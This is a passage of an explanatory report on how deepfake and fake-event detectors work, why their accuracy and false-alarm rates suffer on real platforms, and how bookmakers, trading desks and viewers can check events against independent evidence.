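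### What detectors look for

A detector is usually a neural network trained on recordings labelled real or fake. It gives each new recording a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a recording counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, describe four kinds of trace that video detectors rely on:

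- Spatial traces are faults within a frame, such as a seam around a swapped face. A fully generated scene has no seam.
- Frequency traces are regular patterns in the fine detail of a picture. Systems that combine several generation methods leave patterns that older detectors never learned.
- Temporal traces are flicker and small changes in a face from frame to frame. Newer models remove much of this.
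- Biological traces include blinking, gaze and the faint change in skin colour with each heartbeat. The best generators can now imitate these.

All four must also survive compression, screen recording and the conversion platforms apply to uploads. Speech detectors have a similar weakness. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) identifies new kinds of speech generator as a basic problem for them and adds that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

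### How accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Researchers often report a detector's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, mostly from social media. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower on the video, 48% lower on the audio and 45% lower on the images than on earlier test sets. Poor tuning explained part of the gap. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one simple detector's accuracy on the same collection to 81% with better tuning, close to the best commercial product's 82%.

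Newer generators have again made fakes harder to detect. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. One scored 94.3% on a recent set of face swaps and talking heads, but 49.8% on AI-generated speakers. The best of the nine scored 69.7% on the generated speakers.

Liang and colleagues got worse results from seven detectors with published AUCs of 67.6% to 98.6%. In their tests, the detectors' average AUC was between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on which model had made the clips. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the real videos, the detectors caught on average 6.7% of the fakes from downloadable models and 4.4% of those from commercial ones. Flagging 5% of all videos at random would have worked about as well. The researchers also simulated what happens to a clip as people share it on social media. Another group of detectors, built on language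 models that can process video, caught 46.0% of the fakes before this simulation and 1.4% after it.

Detectors score highly in the laboratory partly because the real clips in a test set usually come from a few collections, so a detector can succeed by recognising the collection. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, separated real from generated clips almost perfectly on one test set by counting the types of frame in each compressed file, without examining the picture. Several detectors that flagged 5% of the real clips in their own test set as fake flagged 15% or more of another real collection. Resetting the threshold for the new collection brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer fakes.

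Retraining detectors helps, but unevenly. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one newer downloadable model. Its AUC then reached at least 93% on three commercial generators it had not been trained on, but only about 70% on a fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining on clips from a different model lowered the detector's average AUC. A platform would therefore have to keep retraining its detector as new generators appear, and couldn't be sure in advance that each update would work.

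Müller and Choong's own software correctly identified 94.5% of voice recordings, far more than their human listeners did. But most of the fake recordings came from public collections, which developers also use for training. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) reports that eight ready-made speech detectors performed substantially worse on speech from current voice generators.

### Ten thousand alarms for a hundred fakes

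As with watermarks, even an excellent detector would raise too many false alarms on a large platform, because fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of a million streams are fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 1% of genuine streams. It would flag 95 fakes and 9,999 genuine streams, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its 10,094 alarms would be correct. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 336 hours of work, but a giveaway stream lasts only a few hours.

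*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula:

share of alarms that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of streams that are fake, T is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and F is the share of genuine streams that it wrongly flags. When π is much smaller than F, the detector flags far more genuine streams than fake ones.

The platform can raise π, the proportion of fakes among the streams it examines, by examining only streams that show a payment address or QR code. Suppose 2,000 streams do, including 90 of the 100 fakes. The same detector now raises about 105 alarms, 82% of them correct, and reviewers can check them all in three and a half hours. The platform misses the ten fakes that show neither, which may instead direct viewers to a link in the description.

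The table also shows a detector that catches 8% of fakes with 5% false alarms, slightly better than the averages that Liang and colleagues measured.

| Streams examined | Detector | Fakes caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All 1,000,000 | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 2,000 with a payment address | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 86 | 19 | 82% |
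| All 1,000,000 | Catches 8%, wrongly flags 5% | 8 | 49,995 | 0.02% |
| 2,000 with a payment address | Catches 8%, wrongly flags 5% | 7 | 96 | 7% |

The weaker detector adds little once the streams have been selected. Of the 2,000 selected streams, 4.5% are fake. Among those the detector flags, the share rises only to 7%, and the detector misses 83 of the 90 fakes. The platform would do better to have people look at all 2,000, which would take about 67 hours, or one working day for eight or nine reviewers. It could shorten the list by starting with channels that have recently taken a famous company's name.

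Like a watermark reader, even an accurate detector would flag lawful AI video and fail to flag old recordings. If 1% of the million streams used generated pictures lawfully, the detector would flag about 9,500 of those 10,000 streams.

The same arithmetic applies to business calls. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting checks to important decisions, such as a large transfer, where attacks are more common and a false alarm does little harm compared with the possible loss. They also point out that even a correct alarm must come before the payment to prevent the loss.

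### Traces that a real event leaves

A real event also leaves evidence outside the video. A football match, for example, appears in the organiser's calendar, and the opposing club and the venue know about it. There may also be ticket sales, other people's photographs, a weather record for the day and an official result. Checking these doesn't require judging the footage.

Software can already do some of this work. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, collected 222 manipulated videos that leading AI models couldn't expose from the footage alone. They then let nine models search the web for related footage and compare it. The best, GPT-5.5, fully explained 43% of the manipulations. It found 88% of the false details in videos that placed real footage in a false context, but only 17% in videos with an inserted AI-generated sequence. A search can expose a relabelled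 match by finding the original footage, which doesn't exist for an invented match. Models released since then may do better.

The journalist Pippa Cuckson exposed a series of invented horse races in the United Arab Emirates without detection software. Hill reports that somebody had entered at least thirteen fictitious endurance races in the database of the international equestrian federation, the FEI, presumably to give horses the record of shorter races that they needed to enter longer ones. After a tip, Cuckson noticed that nearly all the races had been added to the calendar with a day's notice. Between 90% and 95% of the horses had finished, when about 40% normally did. All the riders were from the Emirates, there were no photographs, and some results seemed to be copied from real races.

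Generative AI would make some of those clues easier to remove. It can supply photographs and invent plausible results instead of copying them, but it can't hide that a listing was posted late. Announcing an invented race weeks ahead is risky, because it gives people time to ask about it or turn up.

#### A bookmaker

A bookmaker has the most time, because it can check a fixture before taking any bets. The times below are rough estimates.

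1. Look up both clubs' recent matches on results websites. This takes two minutes, and would have shown that Slutsk had played two days before its invented match.
2. Ask both clubs and the national association whether the fixture exists, using contact details from the association's directory. This takes ten minutes if they answer and perhaps a day if they don't. A call like this exposed the Freamunde match, but only after it had ended.
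3. Ask the venue who booked the pitch. This takes ten minutes. At Freamunde, the existence of a booking proved nothing, since people did play there.
4. Compare any footage with weather records for the place and time. This takes five minutes and mainly catches old recordings.
5. Before paying out, wait for the association or both clubs to confirm the result, which may take a day.

If the first four steps take half an hour and cost £15 in staff time, checking every fixture would cost more than it saved, since even a pessimistic count of invented matches put the average loss at about £10 a fixture. But suppose one fixture in 20 is a late-announced friendly that only one scout vouches for, and nearly all the invented matches are in this group. The average loss in that group would be about £200 a fixture, so the checks would be worth the £15.

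#### A trading desk

A trading desk has only seconds to check a press release. Software can immediately compare it with the copies on the company's website and at its authorised distributor. Calling the company on a number already on file might take five minutes, and other traders will be calling too. Vinci's shares fell 18% in that time after a fake press release.

Waiting to verify a release can also lose money. Suppose a desk holds shares that have fallen 10% on a release that may be fake. If the story is true, waiting two minutes costs the desk another 8% of the original price. If it is false, selling now and buying back at 4% below the original price, roughly where Vinci closed, costs 6%. Waiting is better only if the chance of a fake exceeds 8 ÷ (8 + 6), or 57%. If an automatic check took a few seconds and the wait cost only 1%, the threshold would fall to 14%. Speeding up the check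 therefore does more to stop panic selling than advising traders to be cautious.

#### A viewer

The checks a viewer needs take about two minutes. Typing the company's web address is safer than searching for the event, because the fake Nvidia keynote was the top search result. Anyone who had then opened Nvidia's official stream would have seen Huang giving a different talk. A viewer can also check the channel's older posts, since the fake Tesla channel of 2024 still had posts about video games.

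News coverage of an event is a poor check on whether a giveaway is real, because scammers often attach fake giveaways to real events. Only the company said to be running the giveaway can confirm it.

### Which traces one forger can make together

AI can also generate websites, match reports, spectators' photographs and tables of results, so counting the documents that support an event is nearly useless. A better measure is how many separate people or organisations the fraudster would have to deceive, bribe or hack.

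| Trace | Who controls it | Can one forger supply it with the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Website, press release, emails, social media accounts | Whoever creates them | Yes |
| Spectators' photographs and clips | Whoever posts them | Yes, but they must agree with one another |
| Entry in a scoring app or results site | The site, though users may supply the data | Often |
| Weather record | The weather service | No, but a new video can be made to match it |
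| Ticket sales | The ticket seller | A sales page, but not the seller's accounts |
| Confirmation from the opponent or venue | Separate organisations | Only by deceiving, bribing or hacking each one |
| Official fixture list and result | The governing body | Only with an insider or a hack |

For example, suppose a fraudster would earn £16,000 from a ghost game, and approaching each independent party that the bookmaker consults costs £600 and succeeds one time in five. With one party to corrupt, the expected takings are £3,200 for a £600 outlay. With two, the chance of success is one in 25, so the expected takings fall to £640. The fraudster approaches the second party only if the first agrees, so the average outlay is £720 and the fraud loses money on average. Generated documents don't change that result, provided the bookmaker contacts the parties itself.

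As with checks on company payments, the contact details must not come from the fraudster. If they do, asking a question that only the real person could answer gives some protection. Ho and colleagues cite an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed when the target asked about something the real executive would also know.

Official records aren't always independent. The invented horse races were in the FEI's database. In January 2014, the results of two ski races in Slovenia included a competitor who wasn't there, and officials appear to have taken more than ten seconds off the time of another who had fallen. Hill argues that a whistleblower in such cases would have to report to the people who might be responsible, and calls for an independent agency. Until one exists, a bookmaker is better protected if it asks both the governing body and somebody outside it, such as the opposing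 club.

A lack of independent evidence is a weaker sign of fraud when the event is small. A real Tesla launch leaves hundreds of independent reports, so their absence would be strong evidence of a fake. A genuine friendly between two minor clubs may have no tickets, photographs or public announcement, so it can look much like a ghost game to an outsider. A bookmaker that can't find independent confirmation of such a match can decline to take bets on it.
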